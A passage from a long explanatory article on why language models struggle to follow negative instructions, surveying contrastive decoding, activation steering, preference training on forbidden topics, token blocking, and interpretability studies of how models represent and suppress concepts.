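Ordinary decoding favours lettuce by 0.5, while the adjusted scores favour avocado by 1.0. Without the instruction, lettuce led by 3.5, so the instruction lowered its lead by 3.0. The formula multiplies this effect by 1 + a and leaves the prior alone:

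new lead = prior lead + (1 + a) × effect of the instruction

With *a* = 0.5, this gives 3.5 − 4.5 = −1.0. The same calculation applies to GPT-2's alphabet without H, where the prior lead was 5.7 and the instruction's effect was −2.7. H would still lead by 0.3 with *a* = 1, but would trail by 2.4 with *a* = 2.

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, tested the formula on 11 models and four tasks, including Redefine and a set of familiar sequences with one change. With *a* set to 2, the formula improved performance in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task. For example, Llama 2 13B's accuracy at breaking a repeating pattern when told to rose from 4.1% to 46.5%.

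The paper reports a median improvement of 40% and in one place calls this an absolute increase, but the figure is relative to each starting score. The individual results give a median gain of about 12 percentage points and an average of about 15, half the 30-point average the paper reports. The gains are still substantial, but the models are old, and every task had an instruction that the program could easily separate from the rest of the prompt. When the researchers kept the instruction but weakened it with an extra sentence, the average gain was under one point.

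Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the same formula in *Trusting Your Evidence*, calling it context-aware decoding. It raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 25.8% to 50.6% on proverbs with unusual endings. It also raised accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on questions where the researchers had changed the answer in the accompanying passage. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models gained less and did slightly worse when the passage was unaltered.

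Later tests are less favourable. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) tested the method on three newer models. On questions with swapped answers, the method was no better than ordinary decoding. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 49.4%, against 50.6% for ordinary decoding. Newer models may already follow the passage often enough to need less help.

Tao and Agrawal also used misleading passages that contained a related detail but not the answer. One question asked when the United States normalised relations with China, and the passage mentioned an announcement in 1978, the year before normalisation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.4% of such questions correctly without the passage, 36.2% with it, and 11.4% with both the passage and context-aware decoding. When another model judged the answers by meaning instead of requiring exact wording, context-aware decoding still lowered accuracy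 from 51.3% to 32.5%.

The harm arises because the formula amplifies any effect the added text has on the answer, useful or not. If naming a forbidden word makes the model more likely to use it, contrastive decoding should increase that likelihood further. With no added text, the two runs are identical and the formula changes nothing, so an ordinary burger would still have lettuce.

Two methods try to apply the adjustment only when it is needed. *AdaCAD* (2024) reports that context-aware decoding did about 24% worse than ordinary decoding when the passage agreed with the model's memory. Its own method avoids most of this loss by weakening the adjustment when the passage changes the model's predictions less. Tao and Agrawal go further and ignore the passage for any token where the model makes similar predictions with and without it and is confident without it. This raised Llama's accuracy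 with misleading passages from 36.2% to 66.0% in their main results, but only from 29% to 31% on a subset of 100 questions, so the benefit is uncertain.

Both refinements have trouble with strong priors, because the instruction then barely changes the model's predictions. In the GPT-2 alphabet example, Tao and Agrawal's rule would treat the instruction as uninformative and produce H. A small change can mean either that the added text is irrelevant or that the model is failing to follow it, and the two sets of predictions alone aren't enough to tell which.

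Running the model twice also roughly doubles the computation per token. Many commercial services don't provide the necessary logits, so Tao and Agrawal couldn't use contrastive methods on GPT-5.2.

### Combining examples and steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Bigelow and colleagues find the direction by averaging a model's activations on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on contrasting prompts. In their account, steering changes the model's prior and examples in the prompt supply evidence, so the two effects add up:

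log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The researchers fit a, γ and α to the model's answers. Of these, a is how much each unit of steering adds, γ sets how much the examples add, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value.

If b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5 (all invented), N examples add √N to the log-odds. Without steering, the behaviour has a probability of 27% after nine examples, 50% after 16 and 73% after 25. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, four examples are enough for an even chance. The formula could explain why a few more examples sometimes suddenly change a model's behaviour after earlier ones seemed to do little. Its predictions of the number of examples needed for an even chance had a correlation of 0.97 with the results.

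Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and its effect stopped following the formula when m was too large. In one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect.

Steering shifts the prior whatever the prompt contains, so it can easily spoil ordinary requests. Suppose, as in the first section, that lettuce has a prior of 0.99 and "no lettuce" is worth −3. If a developer adds steering worth −5, the share of "no lettuce" burgers that come with lettuce falls from 83% to 3%. But among burgers whose buyers didn't mention lettuce, the share that have it also falls, from 99% to 40%.

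In their Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues directly compared steering with an ordinary instruction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many directions, some corresponding to recognisable concepts. For each card, they pushed Gemma's activations away from the directions for the forbidden words, without mentioning those words in the prompt. Gemma followed the rules on 55.7% of cards, compared with 34.0% when nothing discouraged the forbidden words and 91.2% when the prompt forbade them.

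The steered descriptions made it easier for a language model to guess the target. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering preserves useful associations that blocking words removes. However, nearly half of the steered descriptions broke the rules, and the forbidden words are good clues, so some of the advantage may come from using those words.

### Training on corrected responses

In the work described earlier, fine-tuning a single layer nearly eliminated errors on ciphers and acronyms, but the researchers had to train for each task separately. A developer would rather train a model once to obey even bans that weren't in its training. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, where a chatbot must avoid a forbidden topic, the "pink elephant", and discuss a preferred alternative instead.

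GPT-4 suggested about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. Another language model wrote conversations in which a chatbot eventually mentioned the forbidden member of a pair, then criticised and rewrote the chatbot's last response. The researchers discarded rewrites that still mentioned it. For DPO, the form of preference tuning described earlier, they used the remaining rewrites as preferred responses and the originals as rejected ones, so nobody had to compare the responses. Producing the 162,000 conversations took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

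The table shows how often models mentioned the forbidden topic in test conversations. None of the pairs in these conversations had appeared in training.

| Model | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

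The prompts with the ban also named the preferred alternative, but this didn't help the untrained OpenHermes models, so offering an alternative doesn't always make a model obey a prohibition. After training, both models obeyed far more often, though they still mentioned the topic in about one conversation in six. GPT-4 did slightly better without this training, so better general post-training may achieve the same result.

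Castricato and colleagues also tried a contrastive method with a guidance scale of 1.5, which corresponds to a = 0.5 in the earlier formula. It made almost no difference. This makes sense for the untrained models, since the ban had little effect to amplify. But the trained 7B model did respond to the ban, and its rate still stayed at 17%, so the method may have been too weak.

The training seems to have preserved the models' ordinary habits. Without a ban, they mentioned the topic as often as before, and their scores on general tests changed little. But those tests might miss subtler problems. One response the researchers considered graceful claimed not to be an expert in photography and then offered advice on still-life painting. That may suit a company that has banned photography from its chatbot, but it would annoy a user who had only asked to leave one thing out. The researchers also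 didn't test bans on whole categories or on several things at once.

### Blocking, checking and retrying

A program can prevent a model from generating a forbidden word by setting the logits of the word's tokens to minus infinity. Candussio and colleagues did this for every token that might begin a forbidden word or a related one, and Gemma then followed the rules on 98.5% of cards. The method can also block allowed words. In English, for example, blocking every token that could begin "lettuce" might also block "let".

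They also tested a version that checks each word after the model finishes it. If the word shares a stem with a forbidden one, the program returns to the start of the word, blocks its first token and continues from there. With this version, Gemma followed the rules on 96.4% of cards, with less risk of blocking harmless words.

Neither version helped GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning enabled. It followed the rules on 97.4% of cards when the prompt forbade the words, but on only 92.3% with blocking and 87.1% with checking. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word itself, which the rules of Taboo forbid but the list of blocked words didn't include. Similarly, a program that blocks the word "lettuce" would still allow "iceberg leaves".

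A simpler approach is to check the finished answer and ask for another if it fails. If attempts are independent and each breaks the instruction with probability v, the chance that k attempts all fail is v^k. With the failure rates from the first section's invented table, three attempts would all fail about 3% of the time for a prior of 0.90, 57% for 0.99 and 94% for 0.999. Retrying therefore helps least against the strongest priors, and it doesn't help at all if the program always picks the most likely token, because every attempt will be the same.

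A model can correct its draft instead of starting again. Castricato and colleagues used this method to produce their training data. The model tended to leave the forbidden topic in when its prompt included the plan that had led the conversation there, so they removed the plan before asking for a rewrite. A model reviewing a burger recipe might likewise do better if it were given only the recipe and the customer's request, although nobody has tested this.

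Checking a model's output leaves its prior unchanged. It also takes extra time, and a bad check can reject good answers or accept bad ones. Finding the word "lettuce" in a recipe is easy, but checking a picture usually requires a vision-language model, whose output may describe the familiar version regardless of what the picture shows.

### When the usual answer is right

Tests that contain only unusual requests can't show what a method does to ordinary ones. Suppose a method raises success on unusual burger orders from 20% to 80% but lowers it on ordinary orders from 99% to 90%. If one order in 20 is unusual, overall success falls from 95% to just under 90%. With these invented figures, the method raises overall success only if more than about 13% of orders are unusual.

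Douglas and colleagues' tasks all contained instructions that conflicted with a familiar pattern, so their results don't show this drawback. Castricato and colleagues measured part of it by running their trained models with and without the ban. A developer could avoid the drawback with steering by steering the model only on orders that exclude something, but the program would then have to recognise those orders reliably, including ones that never use the word "no", such as "I'm allergic to lettuce".

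## What do these failures show about how models represent concepts?

A cook can leave the lettuce off a burger while knowing that burgers usually have it, so a strong association can't be the whole reason why a model fails to do the same. The model may represent burgers differently from the cook, or it may represent them in much the same way but be worse at acting on an exception.

### How people combine concepts

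In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people see some members of a category as better examples than others. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird. Rosch proposed that people organise a category around a prototype, a central example with the usual features, rather than around a definition that every member meets. Under exemplar theory, a rival explanation, people compare a new case with particular ones they remember. Either theory can explain why lettuce seems to belong on a burger even though no definition of a burger requires it.

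Prototypes are hard to combine, though. If "pet" and "fish" had strict definitions, a pet fish would be anything that met both. But a guppy is a typical pet fish without being a typical pet or a typical fish, so averaging the two prototypes won't produce the prototype of a pet fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised this problem in 1981.

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, describe two accounts of how people combine concepts. In the first, people start with the noun's prototype and change one feature, so a purple jacket is an ordinary jacket in a different colour. This method seems ideal for a burger without lettuce, but it can't explain why an ocean view and an ocean wave relate to the ocean in different ways, or why people expect empty shops to lose money when they don't expect this of shops or empty things in general. In the second, people use background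 knowledge, such as the fact that shops depend on customers.

People also keep familiar features when nobody asks them to. In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward reported experiments in which students drew animals from another planet. Most of the animals were symmetrical and had sense organs and limbs like those of Earth animals. When Ward told students that an animal had feathers, they were more likely to add wings and a beak. So people, like models, imagine features in groups. Ward's results show that people have strong defaults, but because he hadn't forbidden eyes or legs, they don't show that people fail to override those defaults when asked.

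### Three explanations for unwanted lettuce

According to what could be called the bundle account, a concept in a model is a set of features that usually occur together, and the model can't reliably change one while keeping the rest. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis have made similar criticisms of image models. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus examines a drawing of a bicycle in which the big gear at the back is labelled "rear brake". Modern disc brakes are often in that position, but the bicycle in the drawing has an older kind of brake. Marcus concludes that the system doesn't understand how the parts work. Similarly, a model that has learned only which things appear together would have no reason to treat the lettuce in a burger as optional, whereas a cook knows that it is because the burger holds together without it.

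According to the late-default account, the model represents the lettuce separately from the rest of the burger and encodes that the user doesn't want it, but its later layers revert to the default when they select the output. This would explain how Llama 3 could write out the letters of "infidel" correctly and then answer "infield".

According to the control account, models have much the same typical associations as people, but differ from people and from one another in how well they suppress them. This would explain why two image models that both draw clocks at ten past ten by default can produce completely different results when a user asks for another time.

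| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Bundle | Changing one feature disturbs others, and a model that fails has no internal representation of the requested exception |
| Late default | The exception is present in the activations during a failure, and changing later activations can rescue the answer |
| Control | Models and people agree on what is typical, and better models make fewer errors while keeping the same defaults |

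A failed output is compatible with all three. In the first section's example, "no lettuce" lowered the probability of lettuce from 0.99 to 0.83. A model with a prior of 0.83 would produce lettuce just as often if the instruction had no effect. Comparing a model's burgers with and without the instruction would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't show why an instruction was weak. The model might have had no way to represent a burger without lettuce, or it might have represented one and lost that representation in a later layer.

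Successes are ambiguous as well. A model that correctly describes a burger without a bun may have removed the bun from its representation of an ordinary burger, or it may have learned about bunless burgers as a separate dish. Researchers have to vary the request systematically or examine the model's activations to distinguish these explanations.

### Can a model change one feature and keep the rest?

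Marcus's bicycle is better evidence that the system poorly represents which parts work together than that it can't separate features. The system put the brake position of one kind of bicycle into a drawing of another, so it had separated features that usually appear together. When Marcus asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, the rear handlebar was shaped like a saddle. He acknowledges that the average person couldn't draw such a tandem either, though anyone who knows bicycles would see the mistakes.

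The clock tests are also evidence against a strict bundle account. One image model never drew the requested times from a text prompt but always did when it had a sketch to follow, so it could separate the position of the hands from the rest of the clock.

Early language models could use individual features to identify a concept, at least when all the features were typical. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, on descriptions of 266 concepts. The descriptions left out the concept's name and listed between one and ten properties that people commonly mention. Given only "A ___ has fur", the larger RoBERTa model guessed dog, cat and fox. When the description also included claws, a large size, brown colouring and living in the woods, the model's top guess was "bear".

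Weir and colleagues scored each guess as 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so first place earns 1 and fourth place earns 0.25. The larger RoBERTa averaged 0.23 when given one property. With ten properties, the four models averaged between about 0.5 and 0.85, so they evidently combined evidence from separate features. But the bundle account predicts trouble only when a feature is missing or unusual, and the researchers never described, for example, a bear without fur.

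Lake and Murphy found more problems in their own test, which used 15 phrases from an earlier experiment by Murphy. People in that experiment had rated a property as more typical of the whole phrase than of either word alone. For "empty stores", the property was losing money. Lake and Murphy gave GPT-2 five versions of each subject, such as "empty stores", "crowded stores", "stores", "regular stores" and "empty things", and checked which one made the property most probable.

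GPT-2 matched people on seven of the 15 phrases, where guessing would match three. It rated rust as more typical of new saws than of ancient ones, and stickiness as more typical of clean bowls than of dirty ones. Two of the seven matches may have come from repeated words, as in "Russian novels are written in Russian". Adding a sentence of context didn't raise the score.

Hill and colleagues trained artificial agents in simulated rooms and grids to obey instructions such as "find not the ball" for some objects, then tested whether they could apply "not" to new ones. In a flat grid, after training with 20 kinds of object, the agents succeeded less than half the time. In a richer three-dimensional setting, they succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time. They had partly learned "not" together with the objects it came with, which is the bundle account applied to negation. A burger model with the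 same weakness might handle "without onions" but fail on "without lettuce". However, these agents were far smaller than current language models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do, as is GPT-2.

Larger models can keep track of arbitrary pairings. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that describe, for instance, a green square and a blue circle. To answer questions about them, a model has to keep each colour attached to its shape. In the larger Pythia and LLaMA models, the activations for each word were roughly a sum:

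activation for the shape = content of the shape + tag *k*

activation for the colour = content of the colour + matching tag *k*

The tags are vectors, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding vectors. Altering them changes which attribute the model assigns to which object, even though the prompt stays the same.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only retrieve ready-made bundles of objects and attributes, because the link between an object and its attribute is separate from both. But nothing in the training data makes squares green by default. A blue banana would be a harder test, since the tag linking the banana to blue would have to compete with a strong prior for yellow.

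### Swapping one concept for another

Newer work on Anthropic's Claude models tests what happens when researchers replace a concept inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method called the Jacobian lens. It refines the logit lens by accounting for the layers between the one being read and the last. They calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the final layer, both at that position and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, from which they compute a score for every token in the vocabulary:

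token scores = W × normalised(J × h)

Here h is the residual stream and W is the model's final matrix. A high score for a token means that, in an average context, h would make the model more likely to produce that token at some point. Each token also has its own direction in the residual stream, so researchers can remove a word or swap it for another.

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for one country with the direction for another, the model's answers usually changed to fit the new country. Swapping France for China changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across all the country tests, 42 of 48 swaps made the new country's answer the most likely one. The same intervention worked less well for months, rarely for animals and never for relations between numbers.

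The country results partly fit the bundle account, since one edit changed four facts together. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a more mixed result from a test in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. When asked, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The swap changed the language Claude named but not the one it wrote in, so the model doesn't store everything about Spanish as a single unit. However, both tests replace a whole concept. A test closer to removing lettuce from a burger would give France a different capital while keeping its language and currency.

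### What an instruction changes inside the model

An instruction could change the model's representation of a burger, or it could leave that representation intact and add information about the exception. If the representation of an ordinary burger remains in the activations, a later layer can still use it.

Park and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether context can rearrange familiar concepts. They assigned ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", to the points of an invented grid and gave a language model long sequences of words that followed paths across it. With enough context, the model's activations suddenly reorganised to match the grid, so that words next to each other on the grid had similar representations. When the words already had a strong order, such as the days of the week, the new arrangement appeared in the activations, but the familiar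 one remained dominant.

This supports the late-default account's claim that old and new structures coexist, and it suggests that strong associations are harder to displace. It doesn't show that the old structure takes over when the model chooses an answer. The prompts were also very different from a burger order, because they gave long runs of examples instead of a single instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar coexistence with short instructions. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They also asked it to imagine a present-tense sentence as past tense, a noun as a verb and a lowercase word in capitals, with 24 examples of each kind. The instruction typically raised the score of the imagined property's name, such as "python", by several standard deviations. The output of a separate probe, trained to detect the property itself from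 the rest of the activations, stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual value. Real examples, such as actual Python code, moved it by three to six standard deviations.

The model therefore represented the instruction without much change to how it represented the code. If "no lettuce" works the same way, the model adds the exception to an otherwise ordinary burger. The exception would then be easier to lose, but the other toppings would stay, as the customer wants. The comparison is imperfect because a request to imagine something doesn't require the model to produce it.

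The study's most direct test of avoidance used prompts that imply something without naming it. For example, a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues kept 63 items on which the model did both reliably, and removed the direction for the implied concept in one of two groups of layers.

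| Where they removed the implied concept | When the task was to name it | When the task was to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers (38% to 54% of the way through) | Performance hardly changed | Failures became about five times as likely |
| Later layers (75% to 92%) | The model named it less often | The model named it even less often than before |

Removing the model's early representation of France made it more likely to say "France" when told not to. Removing the direction for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect. So the model apparently uses the early representation to avoid the answer, while the later representation helps produce it. This is causal evidence that a model may need to represent a forbidden concept to comply with the instruction to avoid it.

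This is the division between earlier and later layers that the late-default account requires, and the earlier patching experiments on redefined words also suggest that a model can represent the requested meaning while the familiar one interferes. But the researchers selected the 63 items because the model succeeded on them, so the test shows how the model avoids an answer but not what goes wrong when it fails without tampering. The starting failure rate was also low by design, so a fivefold rise needn't mean most answers were wrong.

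### Do models and people agree on what is typical?

The control account holds only if models share people's sense of typicality. Weir and colleagues tested this by reversing their task, with prompts such as "Everyone knows that a bear has ___". People most often listed fur, followed by claws and teeth. The larger RoBERTa model ranked teeth first, followed by claws, eyes, ears and horns. Across five kinds of prompt, the correlation between its probabilities and how many people listed each property ranged from 0.11 to 0.39. Some of the mismatch comes from the task, because people asked to describe a bear mention what distinguishes it from other animals, whereas the model only predicts a likely word to complete the sentence.

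In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of more than 40 models with human ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories, which they collected from the original psychology experiments, including two of Rosch's. They grouped the embeddings automatically and measured how closely the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using each model's best layer, the average score was about 0.55.

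Agreement about which members are typical was much weaker. For each item, the researchers measured how close its embedding was to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text, such as Llama. The models had roughly the right categories but not the human ranking of members within them, which is evidence against the control account.

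These correlations come from input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words before any layer processes them. The correlation with human ratings was even weaker at the layers that best separated the categories, although a model could calculate typicality after the embedding stage.

Studies of output probabilities are more favourable to the control account. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024) cites earlier research in which models' probabilities correlated with human typicality judgements. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to sentences placing different items in a given Italian category. The models were sensitive to which example people thought of first, especially when people named few others. The paper describes the agreement in previous studies as only moderate. Word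 frequency may explain part of this agreement, since typical examples often have common names. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to "robin" than to "penguin" without representing robins as better examples of birds.

Shani and colleagues go further and argue that models compress concepts efficiently, while people keep richer distinctions that are useful for reasoning. They score a set of categories by adding the information the categories carry about individual items to the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. A lower score counts as more efficient, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human ones. But the models' groups came from k-means, a method that chooses groups to reduce that squared distance. K-means would probably score lower than human categories even if the models had learned nothing unusual about compression.

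The control account also needs a measure of control that doesn't depend on the failures it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, one could explain any result by saying that control was good or poor. Comparisons with people don't suggest that models lack one particular ability. In the Italian Taboo study, people giving spontaneous descriptions of cards broke the rules more often than a small model with reasoning did, but people were far better than models at counting the parts of altered animals.

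### Telling a model not to think of something

Researchers can test control more directly by instructing a model what to represent and then measuring its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, which told models to think or not think about a word, promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as telling the model to think about them. When the prompt only stated that someone did or didn't often think about aquariums, the difference between the positive and negative versions was much weaker or absent. The models were therefore responding to what they were being asked to do, not just to the word "aquariums" or a nearby "don't".

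The results also suggest that which models have better control depends on what control means. Older models generally had a larger gap between "think" and "don't think", which looks like better control. But if control means keeping an unwanted concept away from the output, the newer Claude Opus 4.1 did better, because the word had faded by its final layer.

Rana's study of forbidden words lacked a comparison prompt that mentions the concept without forbidding it, which Gurnee and colleagues added. They used the Jacobian lens to look for the concept while the model copied an unrelated sentence. The concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. In two of the three kinds of task, the concept was about as likely to appear when the prompt told the model not to think about it as when the prompt only mentioned it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task made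 it much less likely to appear, in every model tested. The third kind of task, counting the characters in a line, didn't follow this pattern.

Both the study and Anthropic's summary compare this with the white bear effect in people. The comparison with a bare mention suggests a simpler explanation, which is that naming the concept activates it and the prohibition does little to reverse this. It also suggests that "lettuce isn't relevant here" might work better than "don't think about lettuce". However, the researchers measured activations during an unrelated copying task, so they didn't test whether the wording changes what a model writes about a burger. Their measure was also generous, since it counted a result as positive if the word ranked first even once, at any layer and position.

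Models can also fall back on defaults when asked what they are representing. Lindsey placed the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test with large open models. These models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete things. In Gurnee and colleagues' version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials. But when they made it claim to have detected a thought without injecting one, its most likely answer was "elephant".
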